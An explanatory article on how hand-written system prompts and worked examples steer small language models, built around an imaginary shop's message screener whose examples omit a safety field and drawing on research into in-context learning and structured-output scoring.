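# Steering small language models with hand-written system prompts and worked examples

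## What a hand-written prompt contains and how its output is judged

A language model is a program that continues text. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), computes which token is likely to come next, adds one and repeats. A developer can change its behaviour by training it further, which changes its weights (the numbers that determine its predictions), or by keeping the weights fixed and changing the text it continues. The simplest way to change the text is to write a prompt by hand. The developer describes the task in ordinary language in a system prompt, which comes before the user's message in every query, and usually adds a few worked examples, each pairing an input with the desired output. Researchers call each example a "demonstration" or a "shot", so a prompt with no examples is zero-shot and a prompt with a handful is few-shot. They call the model's adaptation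 to the examples in-context learning, and it lasts only as long as the examples stay in the prompt.

There is no agreed size limit for a small language model. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) defines one as a model that fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough to serve one user, which in 2025 covered most models under 10 billion parameters (the individual weights). *Less Is More* (2026), an account of building such models into a mobile game, sets the limit at about 3 billion. A looser limit of roughly 14 billion covers most models that developers run locally or in volume, including Meta's Llama 3.2 (1 and 3 billion), Google's Gemma-2 (2 and 9 billion) and Mistral-NeMo (12 billion), all of which *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) lists as popular.

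Teams choose small models for cost, speed and control over data. Individual users can run or fine-tune them on a desktop graphics card, and the smallest run on phones and laptops, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Prompt engineering*, small models are generally faster and cheaper than large ones but less effective at understanding prompts.

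The weakness shows when the output has to be structured, meaning in a fixed form that another program can read. The usual form is JSON, a text format in which an object consists of named fields and their values. According to *Less Is More*, a small model may wrap its JSON in the marks that set off code in a document, translate the field names into the language of the answer, stop halfway, or return valid JSON with wrong values. A truncated object makes the parser fail, so somebody notices, but wrong values parse without an error. A translated field name is a more serious problem than it looks, because the receiving program searches for the English name and doesn't find it.

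### How the parts become one sequence

A language model receives the system prompt, user messages and assistant messages as one run of text, although chat software presents them as coming from separate parties. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used library of open models, explains the conversion. The developer's code passes a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant) and content. A chat template, which comes with the model, writes out the messages in order and adds control tokens to mark where each one starts or ends and which role it belongs to. It then normally adds the tokens that open an assistant's turn. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training chat models, calls the result "a single flat token sequence". The model continues this sequence until it produces an end marker.

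The model therefore receives the rules in the same stream of tokens as the examples and the customer's message. It can tell them apart only by the control tokens, the wording and whatever it learned to associate with these in training, so small mistakes in the template matter. Without the tokens that open the assistant's turn, a model may carry on writing the user's message instead of answering it. Formats also differ between closely related models. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were trained from the same base model, but Mistral-7B-Instruct uses a pair of bracketed tags around the user's text, while Zephyr-7B uses a separate tag for each role. Hugging Face warns that the wrong control tokens make such models drastically worse.

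Some templates have no slot for a system prompt. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) lists the templates of five instruction-tuned models, and those for DeepSeek-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct have slots only for user and assistant text. Developers using such models have to put the task statement at the start of the user's message.

Developers can write worked examples into the system prompt or stage them as earlier turns, with an invented user message followed by the assistant reply they want. AWS's *Provide examples (few-shot prompting)*, a guide to Amazon's Nova 2 models, demonstrates both and describes the system prompt as especially useful for long, complex examples. OpenAI's prompt-engineering guide says examples typically belong in the developer message, OpenAI's name for the system prompt, after the assistant's identity and instructions and before any background material. However, OpenAI's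 overview page, *Prompting*, advises keeping examples in user messages.

### A message screener that loses a field

An imaginary case will serve throughout. A shop that sells household goods uses a small model to screen customer messages. For each message the model should return a JSON object with four fields:

- `category`: billing, delivery or product
- `urgency`: normal or high
- `order_number`: the number as the customer wrote it, or null
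- `safety_concern`: a few words naming any hazard that the customer reports, or null

The system prompt lists all four fields and explains them. Below the list come three worked examples.

| Customer's message | Output in the worked example |
|---|---|
| You charged me twice for order 40317. | `{"category": "billing", "urgency": "normal", "order_number": "40317"}` |
| Do your kettles come in green? | `{"category": "product", "urgency": "normal", "order_number": null}` |
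| Order 40988 should have come on Monday and I fly out tonight. | `{"category": "delivery", "urgency": "high", "order_number": "40988"}` |

Together, the three examples show every category, both levels of urgency, and what to do when a message has no order number. But none of the three customers reported a hazard, so the developer left `safety_concern` out of every example.

Suppose a customer writes that the kettle from order 41260 gave her an electric shock. The model correctly returns the category "product", the urgency "high" and the order number, but omits `safety_concern`. The receiving program treats the missing field as "no concern" and raises no error. The message joins the queue of urgent product complaints, and no one responsible for safety sees it.

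Nothing in this story proves that the examples caused the omission. A small model might have dropped the field anyway.

### Required, optional, null and missing

A schema is the formal list of fields that an output must or may contain, with their types and allowed values. A required field must appear in every output, while an optional field can be left out. A required field can still accept null, which means that the field is present but explicitly empty. A careful developer would treat `order_number` this way, and probably `safety_concern` too. The program could then reject the output about the kettle as invalid because it lacks `safety_concern`. If `safety_concern` were optional, the same output would conform to the schema.

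*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) bases its scoring on these differences. The benchmark tests how well models turn PDF documents into JSON by comparing each output with a reference answer that human annotators prepared. A field can be present (it has data), null or missing, and comparing its state in the output with its state in the reference answer identifies the error.

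| Reference answer | Model's output | Error | In the screener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Missing | Omission | A customer reports a shock; the output has no `safety_concern` |
| Null | Value | Fabrication | A customer gives no order number; the output contains one |
| Value | Different value | Wrong value | Order 41260 becomes 41206 |

Ferguson and colleagues use the word "hallucination" for what the table calls fabrication. They distinguish it from omission because fabrication puts false information into a pipeline, while omission loses true information. In the screener, omission is the more serious error, because an invented hazard wastes a few minutes of somebody's time, whereas an omitted one leaves a dangerous kettle on sale.

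An in-between case occurs when the customer reports a shock and the model writes `safety_concern` as null. The information is lost, but the output still passes a schema that requires the field, so it is safest to count this as a wrong value.

### Measuring the output

Studies of structured output repeatedly use three measures, though the names vary. JSON validity is the share of outputs that parse and match the schema. Field recall is the share of values supplied in the inputs that appear correctly in the outputs. Output accuracy is the share of outputs that are valid and have every field correct.

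In a hypothetical set of 100 messages to the shop, all have a category and an urgency, 70 contain an order number and 5 report a hazard, so a perfect set of outputs would contain 275 values. The schema makes `safety_concern` optional, and the scorer accepts its absence when there is no hazard to report. In this example, the model never writes `safety_concern`. It also wraps four outputs in code marks that the parser rejects, all for harmless messages with an order number, and makes no other mistakes. The last column shows the scores after a programmer adds a line of code to strip the marks.

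| Measure | As returned | With the marks stripped |
|---|---|---|
| JSON validity | 96 of 100 (96%) | 100 of 100 (100%) |
| Field recall, all fields | 258 of 275 (93.8%) | 270 of 275 (98.2%) |
| Field recall, `safety_concern` only | 0 of 5 (0%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| Output accuracy | 91 of 100 (91%) | 95 of 100 (95%) |

A team watching the overall figures would conclude that the screener was working well. The failure is visible only in the recall for `safety_concern`, and only if the test set contains some hazards. If the schema had required that field, validity would have been zero from the start, and the problem would have been hard to miss.

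Recall is also incomplete because it doesn't count fabricated values. Thirty of the messages contain no order number. If the model invented one for three of the harmless messages among them, recall would stay the same and output accuracy, in the last column, would fall from 95% to 92%. The fabrication rate for that field would be 3 in 30, but it would have to be computed separately.

Model output can be valid much more often than it is correct. Ferguson and colleagues gave six leading models of the time 35 documents each, with a schema and no worked examples. Overall, 51% of outputs were valid. On tables of sports results, validity reached 90%, but the pass rate was only 12.5%. Their pass rate is the share of fields that score as correct, with every field of an invalid output counted as a failure, so it resembles output accuracy but is calculated by field. Strict scoring explains some of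 the gap, because a list of athletes could fail as a whole for structural discrepancies even when most of its individual values were right. These were also large models working on long nested records, which are very different from the screener's four-field object, but the screener's validity and content still need to be scored separately. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* scores the two separately for small models, and also tracks cost and how often the software has to hand a task to a larger model.

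### Examples in published code

In *Prompts in the Wild*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026) collected 57,640 distinct prompts from Python code on GitHub and had a language model label their parts. The screener's layout and tasks are typical of these prompts. Of the prompts written for a chat interface, 64% have two messages, and 96% of those have a system message followed by a user message. The screener's two tasks, information extraction and classification, are the third and fifth most common.

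Worked examples are less typical. Basmov and colleagues split the prompts into about 395,000 blocks of instruction, an average of 6.85 per prompt, and sorted the blocks into 42 kinds. "Examples" is not among the ten most common kinds, the tenth of which accounts for 2.9% of blocks, so fewer than one prompt in five would have any examples even if no prompt had more than one block of them.

They also counted uses of prompting techniques, of which 12.9% were requests for structured output and 3.34% were sample outputs shown without an input. These percentages are shares of technique uses, not of prompts. A manual check found 98.5% of the technique labels correct. The sample covers only public Python code that calls either of two popular interfaces, so it leaves out companies' private code. It can also miss examples that a program loads while running, and examples written as chat turns may carry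 another label. The ceiling of one in five is therefore best treated as a rough figure for examples written out in the prompt and labelled as such.

### What the providers advise

Model providers are keener on examples than the programmers on GitHub seem to be. Google's *Prompt design strategies*, the guide to its Gemini models, gives the firmest advice, which is to always include examples and consider dropping the instructions if the examples are clear enough. Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* instead recommends always accompanying examples with clear instructions, because a model might otherwise pick up unintended patterns from them. OpenAI recommends trying zero-shot prompting first, then examples if that fails, and fine-tuning if both fail.

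The guides mostly agree on what examples should show. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says they should be relevant, clearly marked off from the instructions, and diverse enough to cover edge cases and avoid teaching accidental patterns. AWS says they should represent the expected inputs and outputs, from common cases to rare ones. OpenAI's sample prompt for labelling product reviews has three labels and one example for each. The shop's prompt falls short by any of these standards, since its examples should include a rare case like a reported hazard. The guides are vaguer about how many examples to use. Anthropic recommended three to five in June 2026 but had dropped that figure from its guide by December. Both Google guides warn that too many examples can make a model overfit, meaning that it copies them too closely.

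None of this advice comes with published measurements, and most of it concerns the providers' own models, many of them large. The advice has begun to change for the newest large models. In Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Thariq Shihipar, who works on the company's coding agent, writes that examples of tool use now limit these models to a narrower range of approaches, and that the team cut over 80% of the agent's system prompt with no measurable loss on its coding tests. The post does not cover small models.

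One illustration in Google's guide resembles the shop's problem, except that the omission is deliberate. The prompt asks for a fast-food order as JSON with four possible fields: cheeseburger, hamburger, fries and drink. Without an example, the model returns all four and writes zero for whatever the customer did not order. Google then adds one example whose output has only cheeseburger and fries, and asks about an order for two burgers, a drink and fries. The model now leaves out `cheeseburger`, as intended. It also includes `hamburger` and `drink`, which the example did not show but the instruction listed and the customer ordered. This is one hand-picked output from a Gemini model, so it is weak evidence about small models. Still, in this case the model followed the example in omitting empty fields but did not treat the example's two fields as the complete set.

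## What a model takes from worked examples

The model in Google's fast-food illustration picked up some features of its example but not others. One worked example can convey at least four things. The first example in the shop's prompt pairs "You charged me twice for order 40317" with a JSON object whose category is "billing". It shows the output format, a single JSON object with nothing around it. It also shows one allowed answer, since "billing" is evidently a valid category, and that the inputs will be short customer messages. Finally, it shows one case of the rule that links input to output, under which a double charge counts as billing and isn't urgent.

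Developers probably think mostly about the rule when they write examples. Researchers can find out how much each of the four contributes by spoiling it and leaving the other three intact.

### Examples with random labels

The best-known experiment on what models take from worked examples comes from *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers tested six language models of 774 million to 175 billion parameters on classification and multiple-choice tasks, usually with 16 examples per prompt. In one condition, they replaced each example's label with a random one from the allowed set, so a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". Scores fell by at most about 5 points, and the models kept most of the benefit of having examples.

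A random label is right half the time when there are only two to choose from, so the experiments also included examples in which every label was wrong. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, then lost nearly 10 points on classification but still did better than with no examples. Spoiling the other three ingredients usually hurt performance more.

| What the example conveys | What Min and colleagues changed | Effect on the score |
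|---|---|---|
| Rule | Random labels from the allowed set | Loss of 0 to 5 points |
| Kind of input | Sentences from unrelated text | Loss of 3 to 16 points in most set-ups |
| Set of answers | Random English words as labels | Loss of 5 to 16 points |
| Format | Inputs without labels, or labels without inputs | Overall no better than no examples |

The figures for the set of answers apply to models used in the ordinary way, to predict the label from the input. When Min and colleagues ran the models in reverse, scoring how well each label predicted the input, using random words as labels lowered performance by at most 2 points.

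Min and colleagues concluded that examples mainly show a model what an answer looks like and which answers are available, while the rule comes from the model's training. Two features of the study limit how far this applies to a screener. First, the models didn't write freely. The researchers chose the allowed label with the highest probability, so no answer could be malformed or fall outside the set. Second, the tasks were familiar ones, such as judging sentiment, for which a model may already have learned the rule. A model can't have learned the shop's private rules in training, such as treating every late refund as a delivery problem.

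### Examples that contradict the meaning of a label

Newer small models do respond to the rule linking inputs to labels in the examples. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters a written instruction, such as to classify a review as POS or NEG, followed by up to eight examples. Half of the prompts had swapped labels, with NEG on every favourable review and POS on every unfavourable one. With no examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an average accuracy of 69.5% over eight datasets. Its accuracy was 79.3% with eight correct examples and 52.8% with eight swapped ones.

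On the two sets of film reviews, accuracy with swapped examples was 47% and 48%, so about half of the answers followed the swapped rule and half followed the ordinary meaning of the labels. Krishna Kumar's main finding is that the models never overrode the meaning of a label, but the measure behind it counts a prediction only if it matches both the true label and the swapped one. No prediction can match both, so the rate would be zero for any model. The fall in accuracy does show that the examples had a strong effect, though the models did not fully adopt the new rule.

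Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, offer an explanation for the even split. They gave base models (models trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions) the same prompts with natural and with swapped labels, and compared the results to divide each model's preference into a part that followed the examples and a part that followed the meaning of the words. In three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, the two parts were about equally strong, so they nearly cancelled each other when the labels were swapped. The balance changed with model size. In the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the label taught by the examples was about as probable as the other label, while at 8 billion parameters it was typically almost three times as probable. The instruction-tuned version of the 4-billion-parameter model had much the same balance as the base version.

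Small models can also learn a rule that their training could not have supplied, provided the labels have no meaning that could interfere. Gao and Gao used arbitrary words as labels, such as "foo" for one class of sentence and "bar" for the other. Accuracy rose from about 20% with one example of each class to 96% with six. However, this worked only for classes that the model already represented internally. The models did not learn to sort sentences by the third letter of a word, however many examples they were given.

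High accuracy can overstate this kind of learning when there are few possible labels. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) points out that, with five examples and four possible labels, a model can often be right just by picking a label it has seen. The screener's `urgency` field has two values, so a model that picks one at random will be right about half the time.

The safest course for the shop is to choose names whose everyday meaning matches the rule. If a developer used "high" for customers with a high tolerance for delay, the word's everyday meaning and the examples would pull a small model in opposite directions.

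### When every example has the same label

Random labels leave the set of answers intact, but Liu (2026) shrank it in *In-Context Fixation*. The study used six base models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. Each prompt had eight examples in a bare format, such as "barks, fetches sticks: dog", followed by a query. The four tasks each had two labels: dog or cat, positive or negative, hot or cold, and big or small. A model scored a point on a dog query if it gave "dog" a higher probability than "cat".

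When all eight examples were labeled "cat", five of the six models got 0% or 1% of the dog queries right, and the sixth got 12%. With a balanced mix of labels, accuracy ranged from 51% to 86%. Liu ran all four tasks on three of the models, and accuracy stayed below 15% for every pairing of model and task.

The size of the drop means more for some models than for others. Llama-3.2-1B scored 51% with balanced labels, no better than chance, so it had little skill to lose in this set-up. Qwen3-8B fell from 86% to 0%, but with a single exception among the examples (seven "cat" labels and one "dog"), it still got 42% right.

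Liu then replaced the labels with nonsense. When every example had the label "foo", the models gave "foo" more than 92% of the probability for the next word. In a more revealing condition, the eight labels came from five nonsense words (foo, bar, vex, nit and orb), so no single word was the obvious one to copy. Four models still put 42% to 67% of the probability on those five words together and less than 0.2% on "dog", the right answer.

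Liu concludes from this that a model treats the labels in the examples as a complete list of possible answers. The figures support a weaker claim, because between 33% and 58% of the probability went to words outside the nonsense set. The 0.2% also needs to be compared with a baseline. In a version of the task with four animals, three models gave the right answer a probability of 0.2% or less when there were no examples, presumably because a bare description can continue in many ways. Balanced examples raised that to between 33% and 82%. The nonsense labels may therefore have failed to raise the probability of "dog" rather than lowered it.

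Another condition in the four-animal task supports this. Liu used examples labelled cat, bird and fish, but never dog, and then asked about dogs. The probability of "dog" was 3.5% in Pythia-1B, 35% in Llama-3.2-1B and 41% in Qwen3-8B. These figures are lower than with balanced examples, by a factor of 1.6 to 9.4, but far higher than with no examples. The labels in the examples seem to gain the most probability, with missing labels of the same kind also gaining some. Developers still have a reason to include every value that matters in their examples.

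A model can adopt the format of worked examples while their labels separately influence which answer it chooses. Liu changed the sentiment labels to "very positive" and "very negative". Without examples, the models almost never began an answer with "very". With examples that used these labels, they gave "very" a probability of 74% to 98%, whether the examples were all positive, all negative or mixed. The second word then followed whichever sentiment the examples favoured.

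It is uncertain how much of this applies to a deployed screener. Liu gave two instruction-tuned models the same raw text and found gaps of 52 to 87 points between balanced and one-label prompts. Using the proper chat template cut the gap to 18 points in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and reversed it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where one-label prompts did better by Liu's measure. The shop would almost certainly use an instruction-tuned model with its template, so 18 points is a better guide than 86, though it comes from one model. Most of the tests also used single-token answers and no written instruction listing the options.

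### Tracing the effect inside a model

Liu also looked for the parts of the network that produce the wrong answer. These models all process text through a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads, which are components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current position. A component's activations are the numbers it passes on while processing a particular prompt.

Activation patching tests whether a component's activations cause a difference between two outputs:

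1. Run the model on a query about a dog after eight "cat" examples, and record the wrong answer.
2. Run it on the same query after balanced examples, and save the activations.
3. Repeat the first run, but overwrite the activations of a few chosen components with the saved ones.
4. Check how far the probability of "dog" moves towards its value in the balanced run.

If the probability recovers, the overwritten components carried enough information to change the answer. Liu overwrote the attention output of three of Pythia-1B's 16 layers at the last position in the prompt. The probability of "dog" rose from 4.8% to 43.1%, close to the 44.3% in the balanced run. Most other sets of three layers had much less effect, closing 18% of the gap on average.

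Patching four of the model's 128 heads, spread over three layers, closed 88% of the gap. But switching off the strongest heads did not stop the model from answering "cat", and it made the answers to balanced prompts worse. Other heads can evidently have the same effect, so removing a few heads would not fix the problem.

A second method reads off which answer each layer favours. In Llama-3.2-1B, the middle layers favoured "dog" for nearly every dog query, even when all the examples were labelled "cat". The upper layers then changed the answer. Accuracy was 0% after "cat" examples and 49% after balanced ones. This method is known to be imprecise, but here it compares two conditions under the same settings. The comparison suggests that the model had identified the animal correctly before the labels in the examples overrode the result.

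### Copying by attention heads

There are two main explanations of how examples influence an answer. One describes the mechanism inside the model. Its basic part is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. After the screener writes `"category":`, for example, an induction head would find the same characters in the worked examples and raise the probability of the values that followed them, such as "billing".

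Exact matching can explain why a model reproduces field names and punctuation. It can't explain how the model chooses between "billing" and "delivery" for a message it has never seen. Gao and Gao traced a more flexible version in three base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters:

1. As the model reads an example, about twenty heads in the middle layers attach the class of the sentence to the position of its label. The label "foo" might then carry the information that a pleasant sentence came before it.
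2. When the model reaches the query, it works out the class of the new sentence.
3. About ninety heads in the upper layers compare that class with the ones stored at the labels, and copy the labels that match.

The steps and head counts come mainly from Qwen3-4B, although the same general process appeared in all three models. Gao and Gao tested each step by changing it. In Qwen3-4B, disabling twenty of the matching heads roughly halved the odds of the right label, while disabling twenty random heads had almost no effect. The heads they found in the base version also performed most of this process in the instruction-tuned version, so the result is more relevant to deployed models than one from base models alone.

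This process offers a simple explanation for Liu's results, though Gao and Gao did not test prompts with only one label. If every stored label is "cat", the heads can copy only "cat", however well the model recognises a dog. If the stored labels are nonsense words, the heads will copy those words.

Examples must do more than give the model labels to copy. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) gave base Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters a puzzle about a hidden grid with a different fruit at each point. The prompt listed the fruits along a random walk over the grid, followed by pairs of fruits in which the second was two steps to the right of the first. The model had to complete a new pair. Each worked example used a grid with the fruits in different places, so its pairs gave no direct answer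 to the query. Accuracy still rose with more examples, even when the grids in the examples had a different shape.

The layout of the query's grid could be recovered from the models' activations equally well with and without examples. The examples mainly changed how much the models used that layout to answer. This resembles Min and colleagues' conclusion in that the examples brought out an ability the models already had.

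### Inference over possible tasks

The other explanation describes what the process amounts to, whatever machinery carries it out. During training, a model sees text from a great many tasks: reviews with ratings, questions with answers, forms with entries. According to the Bayesian account, which both Min and colleagues and Liu attribute to Xie and colleagues (2022), a prompt leads the model to behave as if it were working out which task produced the examples. It then answers as that task requires. In general form:

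P(task | examples) ∝ P(task) × P(examples | task)

The first term on the right is how probable the task was before the examples, and the second is how probable the examples would be if that were the task. The model's answer is an average over the possible tasks, each weighted by its probability given the examples.

A small calculation shows how this could cause a sudden collapse. Suppose there are only two candidate tasks, "sort messages by topic" and "always write billing", and sorting is 1,000 times as plausible at the start. Suppose also that someone who is sorting carelessly labels one delivery message in 20 as "billing". Each delivery message labelled "billing" is then 20 times as probable under "always write billing" as under sorting.

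| Delivery messages labelled "billing" | Odds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 to 1 for sorting |
| 1 | 50 to 1 for sorting |
| 2 | 2.5 to 1 for sorting |
| 3 | 8 to 1 for always writing "billing" |

The third example flips the answer. But one delivery message with the label "delivery" would rule out "always write billing". Liu accepts that eight identical labels are good evidence that the task has a constant answer, and suggests that the abrupt drop in Qwen3-8B between seven and eight "cat" labels may reflect such a threshold.

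Liu's objection to the Bayesian account counts only against a version in which every candidate task has meaningful answers. Liu argues that five unrelated nonsense words match no task a model would have met in training, so the examples should be uninformative and the model should go back to sensible answers such as "dog", which it did not do. But if the candidate tasks include "write one of the words used so far", the nonsense labels are strong evidence for that task, because they would be extremely improbable if the task were to name the animal. A model could have learned such a task from the many codes and arbitrary tags in internet text.

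The other objection is that the middle layers reach the right answer and the upper layers discard it, which Liu argues no Bayesian calculation would do. But the Bayesian account describes the final probabilities, not the order in which layers compute them. A network could identify the animal first and then determine whether the task is to name it. Liu is also not entirely consistent, calling the results incompatible with the Bayesian account but elsewhere declining to dispute it as a description of the computation.

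The two explanations are therefore compatible, since heads that match and copy labels could be how a model carries out a rough inference about the task. But the fixation results show that a model does not always ignore odd or lopsided labels when the right answer is obvious from the input.

### Written instructions and examples

On the Bayesian view, a written instruction is also evidence about the task. If the instruction already makes the task clear, examples should add less, and vice versa. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues, 2026) provides a test of this with TabLens, a benchmark in which models sort the rows of a table into two classes, such as customers who left and customers who stayed. The full prompt includes the real column names and a description of the task, while the minimal prompt has placeholder names and an instruction that does not explain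 the task.

The score is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive row above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The table shows how much higher the full prompt scores than the minimal one, averaged over 24 datasets.

| Model | No examples | 4 examples | 16 examples | 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.034 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.001 |
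| Qwen3-8B | 0.132 | 0.062 | 0.043 | 0.023 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.137 | 0.060 | 0.036 | 0.026 |

For the two larger models, four examples removed more than half of the written context's advantage, and 64 removed about four-fifths. Two other models, GPT-4o-mini and GLM-4.7 Flash, showed the same decline. With four or more examples, the spread in the results is larger than the advantage itself, so the overall direction is more reliable than any single figure. The tasks were yes-or-no judgements about table rows and did not test whether a written list of JSON fields loses influence in the same way.

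The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, gained little from the written context even without examples. Real column names raised its score from 0.606 to 0.653, but adding the task description lowered it to 0.640. The same description raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.637 to 0.711.

Written rules can also replace examples. Grushina and colleagues had language models generate new datasets, along with the if-then rules that determined every label, and then put those rules in the prompt. Qwen3-8B scored 0.825 with the rules and a task description but no examples, and 0.772 with 16 examples and a description but no rules. Adding the examples to the rules and description raised the score only to 0.829. Examples may therefore add little when a developer can state the rule in full. The test was unusually favourable to written rules, because the prompt contained the exact rules that determined the labels. Even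 with those rules, Qwen3-1.7B scored only 0.732, so a very small model may apply a rule badly even when the prompt states it.

Language models appear to process instructions and examples somewhat differently. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) compared the attention heads that matter most when a prompt describes a task with those that matter most when it gives examples. The two groups differed in part, and heads that were important for instructions played a minor role in learning from examples. Using one group to represent a task presented in the other form reduced accuracy. A prompt with both may therefore lead a model to represent the task in two partly separate ways, which helps as long as the instructions and examples specify the same task.

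Adding examples to an instruction doesn't always help. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) tested 20 instruction-tuned models on simple, self-contained instructions, with no examples and with three. Only 12 gave a larger share of acceptable answers with the examples. Model size didn't predict which ones improved. In the Qwen family, the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters did, but those with 0.5, 7 and 14 billion did not.

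When an instruction and the examples disagree, the model often follows the examples. Krishna Kumar's prompts told the model plainly to classify the sentiment of a review, but eight swapped examples still made about half of its answers wrong. *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (Lou, Zhang and Yin, 2023), a survey of earlier work, describes a study in which models relied so heavily on examples that they disregarded a detailed definition of the task. Those models are now old, and newer ones have had far more training in following instructions. The shop's prompt has a less obvious disagreement of the same kind, because its instructions list four fields and its examples show only three.

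## Why examples that omit a field can suppress it

The shop's model reads one description of `safety_concern` and three complete example objects without it before it reaches the message about the kettle. Whether the model then includes the field can depend on a single punctuation mark.

### A comma or a brace

The model opens the object and writes the category, the urgency and the order number, using field names that appear in every example. After `"order_number": "41260"`, JSON allows only two ways to go on. A comma commits the model to another field, and the only one left on the list is `safety_concern`. A closing brace ends the object. (Many models have single tokens that combine the closing quotation mark with the next character, so the choice is often between `",` and `"}`.)

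The model can omit a field just by writing the closing brace, without going through the four fields and deciding to leave one out. The most likely next token is then the end marker, which leaves no place to report the hazard even if the model has detected it.

The description of the omitted field and the customer's report of a shock both make the model more likely to write a comma after the order number, which leaves room for the field. The examples make a closing brace more likely, because all three end the object there. Attention heads that match and copy earlier text would easily match those three places, since the same field name comes just before each one. This account is an inference from research on labels, such as Liu's, which did not test punctuation.

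The choice is different if the missing field belongs in the middle of the object. Suppose the instructions listed `safety_concern` second. After the first comma, the model would choose between `"urgency"`, which came next in every example, and `"safety_concern"`, which never did. If the model skipped `safety_concern` there, it could still add it later, because the order of fields has no meaning in JSON. It could not do this with a field that belongs at the end, because skipping that field means closing the object.

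The brace doesn't always win, as Google's fast-food illustration showed. How much three braces matter depends on what the model infers from them.

### Counting fields or inferring a rule

Two calculations show how far apart the possible answers are. Both are illustrations with invented starting values, not measurements of any model.

Suppose first that the model only counts how often the field appears. A Beta distribution is a standard way to describe uncertainty about a rate. Beta(4,1) has an average of 4/5, as if the model had already seen five objects and four of them had the field. Each new example without the field adds one to the second number, so after *n* such examples the expected rate is 4/(5 + *n*). It falls from 0.80 to 0.50 after three examples and to 0.31 after eight. The drop is the same whether or not the customers in those examples had a hazard to report.

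Now suppose the model weighs two possible rules: "include the field when a customer raises a concern", with a prior probability of 0.9, and "never include it", with 0.1. Both rules predict that the field will be absent when a customer raises no concern. The shop's three examples therefore fit both rules equally well, and the probability of the first stays at 0.9.

An example in which the customer does raise a concern, but the output still omits the field, is much more damaging. Under the first rule this should happen only by mistake, say with a probability of 0.05. Under the second it is certain. The probability of the first rule becomes

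(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.045 / 0.145 = 0.31.

One such example is enough to make "never include it" the more likely rule. A developer could easily create one by accident. If the shop added `safety_concern` to its schema after writing the prompt, an old example about a heater that smelled of burning might still have only its original three output fields.

| Worked examples in the prompt | Expected rate if the model counts | Probability of "include when raised" if it weighs rules |
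|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Three without a concern, field absent | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| The same three, plus a concern with the field absent | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| The same three, plus a concern with the field filled | 0.56 | 1.00 |

A model that copies its examples is misled by any example that omits the field, even if the field was left out because there was nothing to report. An ideal reasoner would be misled only if the example left out the field when there was something to report.

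These results depend on how much weight the prior carries. Beta(4,1) carries the weight of only five earlier objects, so its average of 0.80 falls quickly when examples omit the field. Beta(40,10) has the same average but the weight of 50 objects, so three examples without the field lower it only to 0.75. A clear instruction might similarly give the model a stronger expectation that a few examples can't easily shift. Nobody has measured how many examples an instruction is worth for a small model.

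The reasoner's immunity also depends on the field being optional when there is no concern. The shop's instructions require null in that case, so the three examples break the written rule. They also show `"order_number": null` for the customer who gave no number, which makes the missing `safety_concern` look deliberate. Suppose the model starts with a probability of 0.8 for "always write the field, with null if there is no concern" and 0.1 for each of the other two rules. The three examples almost eliminate the first rule and leave the others at about 0.5 each. Even an ideal reasoner would then be very unsure whether to report the shock.

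### The nearest measurements

No published study appears to have measured how often a model writes a field when only that field is removed from the worked examples and the rest of the prompt stays the same. The closest test used an older, much larger model and examined empty lists instead of missing fields.

*Thinking about GPT-3 In-Context Learning for Biomedical IE?* (2022) used the original GPT-3 to list the diseases mentioned in sentences from medical abstracts. Up to half of the sentences mentioned none, so the right answer was often empty. The researchers started with two examples, one with a disease and one without, and measured the probability of an empty answer for each new sentence. Then they added another example without a disease.

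| New sentence | Probability of an empty answer, two examples | With one more empty example |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions no disease | 19.4% | 49.1% |
| Mentions at least one disease | 15.8% | 40.9% |

The extra example was correct, so it gave an ideal reasoner no reason to overlook a disease. But the odds of an empty answer rose about fourfold for both kinds of sentence, as they would if the model were copying from its examples.

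The result is weaker evidence about today's small models than the size of the change suggests. With two examples, GPT-3 was almost as likely to give an empty answer when there was a disease as when there wasn't, so it was making little use of the sentence. A model that recognises diseases more reliably might be less affected by the examples. The comparison also had no control in which the third example contained a disease, so some of the rise could have come from adding any third example.

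In a second comparison from the same work, the researchers removed every sentence without a disease from the dataset. GPT-3's recall rose from 35.0% to 59.3%, while the recall of RoBERTa-large, a much smaller model that they had fine-tuned on 100 examples, rose only from 68.7% to 72.9%. A sentence with no disease contains nothing to recall, so removing such sentences from the test can't raise recall by itself. GPT-3's recall probably rose because every example in its prompts now had a disease in the answer.

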